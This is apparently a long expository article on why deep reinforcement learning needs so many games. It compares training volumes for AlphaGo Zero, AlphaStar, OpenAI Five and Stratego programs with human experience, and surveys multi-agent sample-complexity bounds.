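Language is the clearest example, because seven copies of a program that learned to negotiate from scratch could use any code they all understood and would almost certainly not end up using English.

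## How many games does deep reinforcement learning need, and why so many?

The best-known game programs of 2017 to 2019 trained on roughly 100 to 20,000 times as much play as a human expert gets in a career.

### Training volumes from 2017 to 2019

| Program | Game | Experience | Length of run | Multiple of the human yardstick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, short run | Go | 4.9 million games | 3 days | 100 |
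| AlphaGo Zero, long run | Go | 29 million games | 40 days | 580 |
| AlphaZero | Chess | 44 million games | 9 hours | 880 |
| AlphaZero | Shogi | 24 million games | 12 hours | 480 |
| AlphaZero | Go | 21 million games | 34 hours | 420 |
| AlphaStar | StarCraft II | 50,000 decisions a second for each of 12 agents | 44 days | 500 to 1,000 per agent |
| OpenAI Five | Dota 2 | 45,000 years of play | 180 days, spread over ten months | 20,000 |
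| Double DQN | One Atari game | 200 million frames (920 hours) | – | 460 |

For the board games, the amount of human practice used for comparison is 50,000 games, the estimated number Lee Sedol has played. For StarCraft and Dota, it is an assumed 20,000 hours, or ten hours a day for five and a half years. For Atari, it is two hours, the time DeepMind's human tester practised each game before setting the benchmark score.

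*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) gives the AlphaGo Zero figures. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues) gives only a rate for AlphaStar, so its total is an estimate. An agent made a decision about every 0.37 seconds, and the training program used each decision twice. The rate implies about 1,100 years of play per agent if it counts both uses, and 2,200 if it does not. OpenAI (2019) gives the Dota figure, which is equivalent to about half a billion 45-minute games.

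These are the amounts the programs used, which can be much more than they needed. Halfway through its three-day run, AlphaGo Zero overtook the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. AlphaZero overtook Elmo, a champion shogi program, after about a sixth of its training, or roughly 4 million games. OpenAI Five trained for ten months while its developers kept changing the network and the game. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that a new agent trained from scratch on the final set-up used about a fifth of the computation and won over 98% of its games against the original.

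The human totals also leave out what players learn outside their own games. A professional Go player reviews games, solves problems and learns from teachers, who pass on what people have worked out over thousands of years, whereas AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules.

### People and networks learning the same games

*Human Learning in Atari* (Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues, 2017) compared people with Double DQN, a network that learns to estimate the value of each action from the screen image. The team recruited 127 people online and asked each to play an unfamiliar Atari game for at least 15 minutes. They told the players which keys to use but not the rules. The study used two games that the network ends up playing better than people (Amidar and Stargunner) and two that it plays worse (Frostbite and Venture).

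In all four games, people took a few minutes to beat the score the network reached after 115 hours of training. In three games they reached the level of DeepMind's tester within the 15 minutes. In Frostbite and Venture they also beat the score the network reached after 920 hours.

The comparison somewhat favors people. The human curves show each player's best score so far, which can only go up. People also started with a working visual system, while the network had to learn to interpret images. Newer agents have narrowed the gap. According to The Decoder, an agent called BBF averages above human level on Atari after two hours of play.

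A larger study of simpler games found even bigger differences. In *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021) collected play from 300 people on 90 games. Their measure of efficiency combined how many levels a player completed and how quickly. People were more than 100 times as efficient as Double DQN in 67 games, and more than 10,000 times as efficient in 22. In a game modelled on Zelda, people finished all the levels within about 500 steps. Double DQN took 100,000 steps to win four levels and had not won the fifth after a million.

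### One result for hundreds of moves

A game of chess lasts about 80 moves and a game of Go about 150, and AlphaGo Zero's only reward was the result of the game. OpenAI Five made about 20,000 decisions in a game of Dota 2, so Berner and colleagues gave it extra rewards during the game, for example for collecting resources, and found them important for learning. They also reduced the weight of distant rewards, so that for much of training a decision got credit mainly for what happened in the next three minutes. An already skilled agent won more games when they extended this period to between six and twelve minutes. The method could therefore connect a decision with results thousands of steps later, but it had an enormous number of games to learn from.

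### What it costs to compare two moves

Results are also noisy. Suppose one move gives a 50% chance of winning and another gives 52%, and a program tries to find out which is better by playing *n* games after each. The standard error of the difference between the two win rates is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.50\times0.50}{n}+\frac{0.52\times0.48}{n}}\approx\frac{0.707}{\sqrt{n}}$$

It takes about 5,000 games per move to reduce the standard error of the difference between the two win rates to 0.01, or one percentage point. If the true win rates differ by two points, the worse move will still come out ahead about 2% of the time after those 10,000 games. The same reliability would take 20,000 games per move if the difference were one point.

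A game of Go has about 150 decisions. Comparing just two moves at each one would take 1.5 million games, so the games AlphaGo Zero played in its three-day run would have been enough to do this for only about three games.

Large-scale training has the same problem, because each weight update is estimated from a noisy sample. *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (2018) measured the "noise scale" of several tasks, which is roughly how many samples an update can average before adding more stops helping much. For Dota with five heroes a side, it was at least 10 million, higher than for one hero a side. The paper suggests this is because the full game produces more varied situations.

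### How a value network and search share the cost

A value network lets the program avoid playing 5,000 games at every decision, because it uses each result to improve its estimates for many positions. If players with a weak group of stones in a corner keep losing, the network can learn that such groups are bad and lower its estimate for positions with similar groups, even ones it has never seen. The program can then compare two moves using only the network's estimates of the resulting positions.

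The network's estimates can easily be wrong by more than two points, and running it again on the same position gives the same estimate. Search helps by averaging the estimates for many later positions. If each estimate had an independent error of ten points, the average of 800 would have an error of about 0.35. Silver and colleagues suggest that this averaging is why AlphaZero's search works well with a neural network, whereas the minimax search of older chess programs passes the largest errors up to the current position.

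In practice the errors are not independent, because they all come from the same network. KataGo's ring weakness is an extreme case, and even very long searches usually failed to correct it.

Search also gives the policy a training target for every move instead of one per game, and the network plays far better with search than without it. After its 40-day training run, AlphaGo Zero was rated 3,055 without search and 5,185 with it, on a scale where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games.

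The program does this with more computation rather than more games. With 1,600 simulations per move and 150 moves per game, the three-day run took more than a trillion simulations.

Hidden information also adds noise, which a value network can reduce if it sees both sides' information during training. In a test against fixed opponents, AlphaStar's average win rate was 82% when its value network had the opponent's information and 22% when it did not.

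### Finding moves worth learning

If winning takes ten particular moves in a row, with four choices each time, a player moving at random will find the sequence about once in a million attempts. Until then, it has no win to learn from. In the 2021 study, people usually finished the games within 1,000 actions, while Double DQN was still moving mostly at random after that many.

In StarCraft, AlphaStar has about 10^26 possible actions at each step. Vinyals and colleagues describe an agent that has learned to fight with ground units. If it tries building aircraft, it will use them badly and lose more often, so training will discourage it from building them before it has learned to use them well.

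AlphaStar first learned to imitate players from 971,000 recorded human games. During self-play, it was penalized for moving away from the imitation policy and rewarded for following strategies that people had used. In a simplified test of 10 billion steps, an agent with all this help had a rating of 1,540. An agent that learned without human data had a rating of 149, below the 418 of an easy opponent built into the game. Without human data, the method would therefore need more experience than AlphaStar had.

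### Experience that goes out of date

Policy-gradient methods such as PPO estimate how to improve the current policy, so games played by an older version are poor training data. Berner and colleagues measured this effect early in training. Learning slowed markedly when the data came from a policy about eight versions behind, a gap of only a few minutes in a run of many months. Using each sample two or three times could halve the speed of learning, and using it eight times could prevent the agent from becoming competent.

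At first, the team's computers sent the training program only complete games, some of them hours old when they arrived, and the resulting updates were often useless or harmful. In the final system, they sent about 30 seconds of play at a time, and the program used each sample about once before discarding it.

They also used more samples to save time. Increasing the data per update eightfold, from 123,000 time steps to 983,000, let the agent reach the same skill in about 2.5 times fewer updates, but it needed roughly three times as much experience in total. The time saved mattered more than the extra experience to a team that could run thousands of games in parallel.

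### Opponents that keep changing

In self-play, the opponents also change, so what the agent has learned can stop working, or the agent can forget it. In another of AlphaStar's simplified tests, an agent that trained only against its latest version won an average of 46% of games against the earlier version that beat it most often. Mixing in games against past versions raised this to 71%.

Training against old versions uses many games on opponents the agent already beats nearly every time. AlphaStar therefore played harder past opponents more often, for example in proportion to the square of the agent's chance of losing to them. An opponent that wins half the time then gets 25 times as many games as one that wins a tenth of the time. Even so, only three of AlphaStar's 12 agents were main agents, and the other nine were exploiters.

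This cause matters less in Go. AlphaGo Zero improved steadily and did not cycle or forget, although it trained without a league.

### Starting without prior knowledge

After three hours of training, AlphaGo Zero played like a human beginner, greedily capturing stones. Ladders, forced captures that can run across the whole board, are among the first things people learn in Go, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only much later in training.

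However, learning from human games would not have reduced AlphaGo Zero's training much. A network with the same design that learned from expert games played better at first, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it within 24 hours, or about 1.6 million games.

The advantage people get from prior knowledge is clearer in video games. *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018) changed a game's graphics to remove familiar visual cues, and the time people needed to solve it rose from about two minutes to more than 20. The most important knowledge was general, such as expecting a screen to contain distinct objects and things that look alike to behave alike.

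The 2017 Atari study supports this. Blurring the birds and fish in Frostbite, so that players could see objects but not what they were, made no clear difference to first-game scores (417 points against 356). The average rose to 1,848 when players read the manual first and to 1,144 when they watched someone else play for a minute and a half, neither of which Double DQN can do.

EMPA, the program in the 2021 study, was designed with such knowledge built in. It guesses a game's rules, seeks out collisions between objects it has not yet seen touch, and plans with the rules it considers most likely. In 79 of the 90 games, its efficiency was within a factor of ten of people's. But EMPA receives a list of objects instead of an image, and it describes rules in the language the designers used to write the games. Its results show how much the right knowledge helps, but not how a program could acquire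 it.

Language models may be one way to learn from fewer games. In *Reason to Play*, Botos, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested eight reasoning models, which write out their thinking before acting, on 12 games that 32 people had learned. The models received the positions and colours of objects as text and general hints about such games, but not the rules. Most needed about as many steps as people to win a level for the first time. Double DQN needed far more, as did EfficientZero, a reinforcement learning agent that plans with a learned model of the game. People solved 75% of levels, the best reasoning model 65% and Double DQN 28%.

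The reasoning models are also neural networks, so neural networks are not inherently slow learners. But these models had already trained on an enormous amount of text, and could reuse what they had learned in every game.

### Do sample counts matter?

Berner and colleagues treat the need for many games as a problem that faster computers can solve. They expect their methods to work on any continuous zero-sum game between two teams, provided that computers can simulate hundreds of thousands of copies of it at once. OpenAI had thought it would need new kinds of algorithm for Dota, but found that it mainly needed scale. From this point of view, the number of games AlphaZero needed doesn't matter to a chess player, because the training took less than a day.

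OpenAI Five's public test supports this view. Over four days, the system won 99.4% of 7,257 games against anyone who wanted to play. Many of the losing teams gave up early, but it also won 99% of the games that people finished. Its training had included randomly chosen heroes and items, which seems to have prepared it for most of what people tried.

Tsividis and colleagues take the opposite view in the 2021 study. They think deep reinforcement learning needs so many games because it lacks the models of objects, causes and goals that people use. In one of their examples, a game about catching butterflies, Double DQN learned four levels in as few as 20,000 steps but failed to learn the fifth, where the obstacles were slightly different, in the rest of a million steps. This example is weaker evidence than it seems, because four layouts give an agent little chance to learn what layouts have in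 common.

Even in a simulator, experience can be scarce. OpenAI's Dota games ran at about half normal speed on each machine, and at its peak the project used more than 1,500 graphics processors to update the network alone. When the team expanded the pool of heroes to 25, play with the new ones reached about the 95th percentile of players but was improving too slowly to reach professional level before the final. OpenAI wrote that needing so much experience could be impractical outside simulation and that reducing the amount was a next challenge. As a possible way around the problem, it pointed to a robotic hand that learned to turn a block entirely in simulation and then did it in reality.

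If needing many games only means more computation, a program's weaknesses should shrink as it plays more, and it should cope with small changes to the rules or unfamiliar opponents. OpenAI Five's results fit that prediction, but KataGo's do not, since newly trained attackers kept beating it after each attempt to fix its weaknesses.

If needing many games reflects a worse way of learning, a program that learned from few games should have some advantage besides needing less training. One test would be to take two equally strong programs, one trained on few games and the other on many, change a rule, and count how many games each needs to recover. Botos and colleagues provide indirect evidence. Once EfficientZero had won a level, it typically needed 40 steps to win it again, close to the 32 that people needed. Slow learning had still produced an efficient solution, although only for a level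 it already knew.

The dispute is sharper in games with three or more independent players, because a simulator can reproduce the rules exactly and still model the other players wrongly. Faster simulation might not have taught DORA the conventions of human Diplomacy players, because the scarce samples were games with people.

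## Does each added player raise the amount of experience needed?

When players move simultaneously, as in Diplomacy, each added player multiplies the number of possible combinations of moves. If each player has ten moves, two players have 100 combinations, four have 10,000 and seven have ten million. In Diplomacy, each of the seven players starts with at least three units, and each unit has about 26 possible orders, so there are more than 10^29 combinations for the first turn.

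The result of a move depends on what every other player does, so a program that builds a complete table of results has to try every combination of moves at least once. With seven players and ten moves each, that takes ten million tries at a single position, about twice the number of games AlphaGo Zero played in its three-day run. Researchers call this problem the curse of multiple agents.

The problem remains when players take turns, as in poker or mahjong. Only one player moves at a time, so each position has few moves to compare. But if seven players take one turn each, with ten possible moves per turn, they can reach ten million different positions, and the program has to learn about those instead.

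Even a second player raises the amount of experience needed. According to *Model-Based Multi-Agent RL in Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Zhang, Kakade and colleagues, 2020), a program that learns how the whole game works before looking for an equilibrium needs a number of samples proportional to *A* × *B*, where *A* and *B* are the players' numbers of moves. If the program knows the payoffs while it samples, the proven minimum grows only with *A* + *B*. With ten moves each, these factors are 100 and 20. The data from the first approach can be reused for any payoffs the programmers choose later.

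A player doesn't need the whole table because, while the other six players keep their policies fixed, it needs only ten averages, one for each of its own moves. Whether these averages are enough depends on what the program is trying to learn.

### The price of a Nash equilibrium

Song, Mei and Bai (2022), in *When Can We Learn General-Sum Markov Games*, restate a 2016 result by Aviad Rubinstein about very simple games. Each of *m* players chooses one of two moves, once, and the payoffs involve no luck. The learner may name a move for every player and see what each would earn. It wants an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can gain more than a small amount ε₀ by changing alone. The number of combinations it must look at is at least

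$$2^{\Omega(m)}$$

Ω(*m*) means the exponent grows at least in proportion to *m*. If the exponent were *m*/2, for example, 30 players would require about 33,000 looks and 60 players about a billion.

The obstacle here is a lack of information, which unlimited computing power would not fix. It is separate from the difficulty of computing an equilibrium, which remains even when the learner knows every payoff. Requiring the game to be zero-sum does not remove the obstacle, because adding a banker, as in the example of the two drivers, turns any of these games into a zero-sum game with one more player.

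The result has little bearing on games with three or seven players, though. With seven players and two moves each, there are only 128 combinations to try. The result also applies only to the worst possible games, and to learners whose chance of failure shrinks exponentially as players are added. It rules out a method that needs little experience and almost always works in every large game, but a particular game could still be easy.

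### Why a coarse correlated equilibrium is cheaper

Song and colleagues also prove that the players can learn an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium in roughly

$$\frac{H^5\, S\, \max_i A_i}{\varepsilon^2}$$

games. *H* is the number of steps in a game, *S* the number of positions and *A_i* the number of moves that player *i* has, so max *A_i* belongs to the player with the most moves. Each step pays between 0 and 1, and ε is the most that any player could still gain in a whole game by abandoning the plan. The formula leaves out constants and logarithms. The number of players appears only inside a logarithm, so it hardly matters.

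For a toy game with ten steps, 100 positions and ten moves per player, and with ε set to 1 (a tenth of the largest possible total reward), the formula gives 100 million games whether there are two players or seven. Halving ε would quadruple the number.

Jin, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *V-Learning*, independently reached the same bound. Ordinary methods for such games store a value for every combination of moves in every position, which means ten billion values in the toy game with seven players. In V-learning, each player learns alone and stores its own move probabilities and one value for each position and step, 1,000 values in all.

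At the start, each player's value estimates are as high as the rules allow, and all its moves are equally likely. In position *s* at step *h*, the player draws a move from its policy, receives a reward *r* and sees the next position *s′*. It does not need to know what the others played. It then updates its estimate:

$$V_h(s) \leftarrow (1-\alpha_t)\,V_h(s) + \alpha_t\big(r + V_{h+1}(s') + \beta_t\big), \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{H+1}{H+t}$$

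Here *t* counts the player's visits to this position at this step, and α_t is the weight of the new observation. In a ten-step game the weight is 1 on the first visit, 0.55 on the tenth and 0.1 on the hundredth. Recent visits count for more because the estimates for later positions improve over time. The bonus β_t shrinks as visits accumulate, so it keeps the estimates of rarely visited positions high and the player goes back to them.

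Next the player adjusts its policy for that position with a no-regret method much like Hedge. Hedge requires the result of every possible move, but the player saw the result of only one. The player corrects for this by dividing that result by the probability of choosing the move. Suppose a move has an average loss of 0.6 and the player chooses it 20% of the time. The player records an average loss of 3 when it makes the move and 0 when it does not, so the recorded loss still averages 0.6 overall. Moves with high recorded losses then become less likely.

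A no-regret guarantee holds whatever the opponents do, so the bound on each player's regret depends only on how many moves that player has and how often it has visited the position. The player with the most moves needs the most games, and since all the players learn from the same games, that number is enough for the others too.

The learned policies are less convenient to play. The players pick a random game from training, and at every step they switch to the policies they were using on some earlier visit to the same position. They must all pick the same visits, so Jin and colleagues have them share a random number before the game begins. This number is the coordinating signal of a coarse correlated equilibrium. In a two-player zero-sum game, the players still have an approximate Nash equilibrium without the signal, but with three players the theorem gives no guarantee without it.

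Each player must also remember its policies from the whole of training, whereas a neural network normally keeps only the latest.

Learning a correlated equilibrium, in which no player gains by ignoring a recommendation after seeing it, takes more experience. The bound grows with the square of the largest number of moves any player has, because each player has to check what it would have gained by replacing each of its moves with each of the others.

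### Potential games

In some games, such as potential games, players can find a Nash equilibrium without the amount of experience growing exponentially with the number of players. A potential game has a single function, the potential, that changes by exactly as much as a player's own result whenever that player alone changes policy. The simplest case is a game in which everyone shares the same score, because the score itself is the potential.

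Song and colleagues' method for these games, Nash-CA, lets the players improve in turn. In each round, every player looks for a better reply while the others stand still, which is an ordinary single-player learning problem. The program estimates what each reply would gain, adopts only the best one, and stops when no estimated gain exceeds ε/2. Each change raises the potential by at least about ε/4. The potential cannot rise forever, so if it lies between 0 and Φ, there are at most 4Φ/ε changes. The number of games is roughly

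$$\frac{\Phi\, H^3 S \sum_i A_i}{\varepsilon^3}$$

Φ is at most *mH*, so if every player has the same number of available moves, the bound grows at most with the square of the number of players. Going from two players to seven multiplies the bound by at most about 12, while the number of possible move combinations, with ten moves available to each player, grows by a factor of 100,000.

Rock-paper-scissors shows why competitive games rarely qualify. The players can take turns switching to the hand that beats the other's, and each switch would have to raise the potential. After a few switches they are back where they started, so the potential would have to be both higher than before and the same. Poker and mahjong contain similar conflicts.

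### How close the bounds are to the minimum

Li, Chi and colleagues (2022), in *Minimax-Optimal Multi-Agent RL in Markov Games With a Generative Model*, reduced how much the experience needed grows with the length of the game. Their algorithm, Q-FTRL, assumes a simulator that can start from any position and try any combination of moves. It needs about *H*⁴*S*Σ*A_i*/ε² samples for a coarse correlated equilibrium, where a sample is one step and Σ*A_i* is the number of moves available to each player, summed over all players. In the toy game with seven players, that is 70 million steps, or seven million full games.

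If each player has ten moves, the part of each bound that depends on the players grows as follows. The bounds also differ in their powers of *H* and ε, so only the growth along each row can be compared.

| Method | What it finds | 2 players | 4 players | 7 players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learn the whole game, then solve it | Nash or coarse correlated equilibrium | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Nash-CA | Nash equilibrium, potential games only | 40 | 160 | 490 |
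| Q-FTRL | Coarse correlated equilibrium | 20 | 40 | 70 |
| V-learning | Coarse correlated equilibrium | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, prove that any method needs at least about *H*⁴*S* max *A_i*/ε² samples in some games. Q-FTRL therefore has little room for improvement when there are few players, but it is unknown whether the sum over players in its bound can be reduced to the maximum. Chen and colleagues conjecture that it can, in which case extra players would add almost nothing to the experience needed for this kind of equilibrium.

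*Breaking the Joint Action Space Dependence in Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, 2026) extends these results to games whose real rules differ somewhat from the simulator's. Each player prepares for the worst case within a fixed distance of the simulated game. Earlier methods for the standard version of this problem needed samples for every combination of moves. Wang's method needs a number of samples proportional to the largest *A_i*, but that number also grows with 1/ε⁴ instead of 1/ε².

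The trade lowers the bound only when a game has enough players. Suppose a game has ten steps and ten moves per player, ε is 1, and the probabilities of what happens next may be off by up to 0.1. Ignoring constants and logarithms, Wang's bound is 100 times higher than the older one with four players but ten times lower with seven.

The table-based bounds all grow with the number of positions. *Provable Memory Efficient Self-Play Algorithm for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) gives Go, which it counts as having 2^361 positions, or about 10^108, as an example of a game that meets its conditions. A bound proportional to that number exceeds AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million games by about a hundred orders of magnitude. The paper's method saves memory in two-player games, but the version for more players again needs samples in proportion to the number of combinations.

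A learner can avoid depending on the number of positions by describing each position with *d* features chosen in advance and estimating its value as a weighted sum of them. *Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games* (2026) does this for games with uncertain rules. After *T* rounds of play, its learner's average shortfall is about *d* max *A_i* *H*²/√*T*, which does not depend on the number of positions or combinations of actions. But the proof assumes that suitable features are already available, whereas a neural network learns its own features during training.

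### What the bounds leave out

These theorems assume that every player sees the whole position, so they do not directly cover games with private cards. They are also about the experience needed to reach an equilibrium, which may be the wrong target with three or more players. A coarse correlated equilibrium can include strictly dominated choices, and it may work poorly against opponents who don't share the signal. V-learning would not help DORA play Diplomacy with humans, who never saw its training games.

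Exponential growth can also return in methods such as double oracle, which need a result for every combination of policies in their pool. With ten policies, a full table has 100 entries for two players and ten million for seven. Even if the seats are interchangeable, six opponents drawn from ten policies can form 5,005 line-ups. A program can draw line-ups at random instead of testing them all, but it will then test most of them rarely or never.

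### Noisier results, but more of them

The most common worry about extra players is that they make each game's result less informative. Suppose equally strong players compete for a single win, and a certain move raises a player's chance of winning by a relative 4%. With two players, the chance rises from 50% to 52%, which takes about 5,000 games per move to detect. With four players, it rises from 25% to 26%.

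To keep the same reliability, the standard error must stay at half the difference between the two win rates. The number of games to play after each move is then about

$$\frac{8\,p(1-p)}{\Delta^2} = 5{,}000\,(n-1), \qquad p=\frac{1}{n},\quad \Delta=\frac{0.04}{n}$$

Here *p* is the ordinary chance of winning and Δ is the improvement. The formula gives 15,000 games for four players and 30,000 for seven. These figures are illustrative rather than measured, and they depend heavily on the assumption that the advantage shrinks in proportion to *p*. If the move added two percentage points whatever the number of players, seven players would need only about 2,400 games, fewer than two players would.

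Self-play also produces more data per game as the number of players increases, because the same network can learn from every seat. If the seats are alike and each tries the two moves independently, an *n*-player game provides *n* samples instead of one.

| Players | Games per move, learning from one seat | Games per move, learning from all seats |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5,000 | 2,500 |
| 4 | 15,000 | 3,750 |
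| 7 | 30,000 | about 4,300 |

The last column stays below 5,000 however many players join, so in this illustration extra players at most double the number of games. The number of decisions still grows with *n* − 1, because a game with more players contains more decisions, and the program has to compute each of them. How much extra players raise the experience needed therefore depends partly on whether one counts games or decisions.

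Seats also differ more in some games than in others. The seven Diplomacy powers start in different places with different neighbours, so what the network learns playing France helps it less when it plays Turkey. In poker, seats differ mainly in betting order and players rotate through them, so almost everything the network learns in one seat applies in the others.

A November 2026 experiment suggests that training on data from every seat does not improve results in proportion to the extra data. *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* trained a language model on games in which a majority tries to identify a hidden player. The model's win rate rose from 56.7% to 68.1% after 40 training steps when it learned from one seat, with the other players fixed, and to 68.6% when it learned by self-play.

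With longer training, learning from one seat was more stable than self-play and did better on games the model had not trained on. One likely reason is that the single-seat version's teammates and opponents never changed, whereas in self-play they changed with every update. The single-seat version performed best after 180 steps, when it won 81.1% of the training games. The experiment compared training steps and did not measure how many games each method needed to reach a fixed level. It also started from a pretrained language model, so the result may not carry over to a network that starts from random weights.

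### Few experiments vary only the number of players

Few experiments have tested the effect of player count directly, by training the same network on the same game with two, three, four and more players and counting the games it needs to reach a fixed standard.

The closest evidence comes from *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019), which trained two learning programs, Rainbow and ACHA, on the cooperative card game Hanabi with two to five players. Both scored lower as players were added, Rainbow gradually and ACHA with a sharp drop at five. With more than two players, both scored below every hand-written program in the comparison, so better play was clearly possible.

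This is some evidence that extra players make learning harder, but it does not show how much more experience would have closed the gap. The study compared scores after training, and scores may be lower partly because the game itself is harder. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026), language models' Hanabi scores also generally fell as players joined, though the models were not trained separately for each number of players. But when the models had to keep track of the game on their own, all but one did worse with two players than with three or four, largely because the two-player version penalized tracking errors more heavily.

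Adding players also slowed learning in a small competitive game. *Fast Convergence of Optimistic Gradient Ascent in Network Zero-Sum Extensive Form Games* (2022) tests a version of Kuhn poker in which several players compete in pairs, each using one policy against all their opponents. Self-play keeps most of its two-player guarantees in polymatrix games like this one, but the method still took much longer to converge with more players. The researchers limited each of five players to two opponents to keep that time down, since the number of pairings mattered as well as the number of players. The method used tables and exact payoffs instead of sampled games, so noisy results did not cause the slowdown.

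Competitive games also lack a common measure of progress across player counts. *Accelerating Nash Equilibrium Convergence in Monte Carlo Settings* (2023) tested poker algorithms with two, three and six players. In the two-player game it measured progress by exploitability, and its new method was 20% to 30% faster than the standard one. With more players, it had to have the algorithms play against each other and compare their winnings. That comparison shows which algorithm is ahead, but not whether either learned more slowly with six players than with two.

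Comparing published programs does not show whether each added player raises the amount of experience needed. Suphx became one of the strongest players of four-player mahjong with fewer games of self-play than AlphaGo Zero used for two-player Go. But Suphx had already learned from human games, and it did not have to beat the best mahjong players by a wide margin.

The Generals.io simulator that Straka and Schmid released now makes a cleaner comparison possible, because researchers could change the number of players while keeping the rules, the network and the computing budget the same. Straka and Schmid leave learning in free-for-all games to future work.

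## What has cut the number of games needed?

The clearest comparison comes from Stratego, a two-player game that two programs learned by self-play a few years apart. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces of different ranks on a ten-by-ten board and tries to capture the other's flag. A player sees where the opposing pieces stand but learns a piece's rank only when it fights. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022), the paper on DeepMind's DeepNash, reports about 10^66 possible starting arrangements for each player, compared with about 1,000 possible pairs of starting cards for a poker player.

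DeepNash played about 5.5 billion games against itself, based on its team's figures of 7.21 million weight updates with 768 games each. Axios reported the same total in *Two new AI systems beat humans at complex games* (2022). Ataraxos, a later Stratego program, played 163 million. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) put its cost at a few thousand dollars in *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search*. Nature published the work on September 30, 2026 (Zewe, *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego*, 2026).

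| | DeepNash | Ataraxos |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play games | about 5.5 billion | 163 million |
| Hardware | 1,024 Google chips for two to three months | 16 graphics processors for a week, plus four for four days |
| Estimated cost | $3 million to $4.5 million | a few thousand dollars |
| Lookahead search during play | No | Yes |
| Best-known result against people | 42 wins in 50 games on the Gravon website | 15 wins, 1 loss and 4 draws against Pim Niemeijer |

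The hardware figures and the estimate of DeepNash's cost at 2025 prices come from an Ars Technica article that Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026) quotes. Axios reports that DeepNash took four months to train.

DeepNash ranked third on Gravon, the largest online platform for Stratego. Niemeijer is a four-time world champion who has been ranked first for more than 600 weeks. Ataraxos played a fixed policy in the series, and Niemeijer knew this, so he could search for a weakness and exploit it repeatedly. AtaraxosAI's *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer* reports that Vincent de Boer, a three-time world champion, considered this a large handicap for the program. If the two had been equally strong, Ataraxos would have won at least 15 of the 16 decisive games in only about one in 3,900 series. InternetUA's *ШІ Ataraxos переміг багаторазового чемпіона світу зі Stratego* (2026),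 a Ukrainian news report, says that Ataraxos also won 38 of 40 games against challengers at the 2025 world championship.

Twenty games still give a person little time to find the kind of hole that a specially trained program found in KataGo.

### Fewer games and cheaper games

Ataraxos played about 34 times fewer games than DeepNash, but Sokota and colleagues estimate that it used about 500 times less computation, so each game must have taken about 15 times less. Only the reduction in games is a gain in sample efficiency. The reduction in computation per game comes from engineering, such as a simulator that plays millions of moves a second on graphics processors.

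Ataraxos also trained on about 100 times fewer examples than DeepNash, which works out to about a third as many moves per game. Straka and Schmid tested the effect of training on only some of the moves in their 2026 Generals.io agent, which borrows an idea from Ataraxos. Their agent trains on only the 25% of moves whose results differed most from the value network's predictions. Many of the moves it drops come from positions where the game is already decided.

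In Straka and Schmid's test, filtered and unfiltered runs learned about equally fast per frame of play, so the filter did not reduce the number of games needed. It did shorten each update, which let the program play more games with an improved policy in the same time. After 24 hours on one processor each, the filtered runs were 150 to 250 rating points ahead, enough to win roughly 70% to 80% of games.

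Even 163 million games is a lot. A person who played ten games a day for 50 years would finish about 180,000.

### Large changes early, small changes late

Self-play tends to cycle through strategies when information is hidden, and both Stratego programs control this with regularisation, a penalty that pulls a policy towards a reference policy. DeepNash used regularised Nash dynamics, which keeps the strength of the pull fixed and updates the reference policy. Perolat and colleagues explain that a stronger pull makes each round of training settle faster and more reliably, but the policy settles closer to the reference, so the program may need more rounds to get near an equilibrium.

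Ataraxos was trained using magnetic mirror descent with a pull towards random play. Its developers made large changes to the policy early in training and small ones later, and they gradually weakened the pull. A strong pull keeps early training stable but leaves mistakes in the policy, and weakening it reduces them. If one move is worth 0.1 more than another on a scale from −1 to 1, the policy settles on playing the worse move 27% of the time with a pull of strength 0.1, and 0.7% of the time with a strength of 0.02.

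Even unlikely mistakes matter in a long game. A player with a 0.1% chance of blundering on each move has a 39% chance of blundering at least once in 500 moves. Opponents could exploit this in DeepNash by moving pieces back and forth until the program made an error. DeepMind's team dealt with this by removing moves with a probability below 3% in the last phase of training.

Sokota and colleagues think that their schedules for weakening the pull and shrinking the updates are critical. Straka and Schmid tried three pairs of schedules in Generals.io, with one run each, and the three agents ended up about equally strong. They suspect that the starting and final values matter more than how the values change in between.

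Both teams also deployed an average of the network's recent weights instead of the latest ones, which takes almost no extra computation and gets more skill from the same games. In Straka and Schmid's three large runs, after the first few thousand updates, the averaged network led the latest one by 65 rating points on average, equivalent to winning about 59% of games against it. They think the averaged network keeps some ability to beat opponents that the current network no longer meets. The theorem that average play approaches equilibrium does not cover this method, because a network with averaged weights does not play the average of the policies.

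The proofs behind both kinds of regularisation assume two opposed sides, so they gave no guarantee for Solly, the Liar's Poker program, which used DeepNash's method with three players. Weakening the pull may also cause trouble that two-player games don't have. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's majority-vote game, when the pull towards random play has a strength of 1 or more, the copies in self-play can settle only on choosing 0 or 1 by coin toss. At a strength of 0.5 the coin toss is no longer stable, and the copies settle on playing the same number about 98% of the time, with chance deciding which. A weaker pull brings a Stratego program closer to an equilibrium that is safe against anybody, but in the majority-vote game it commits the program to one of two equilibria, and new opponents may have settled on the other.

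### Guessing the hidden pieces

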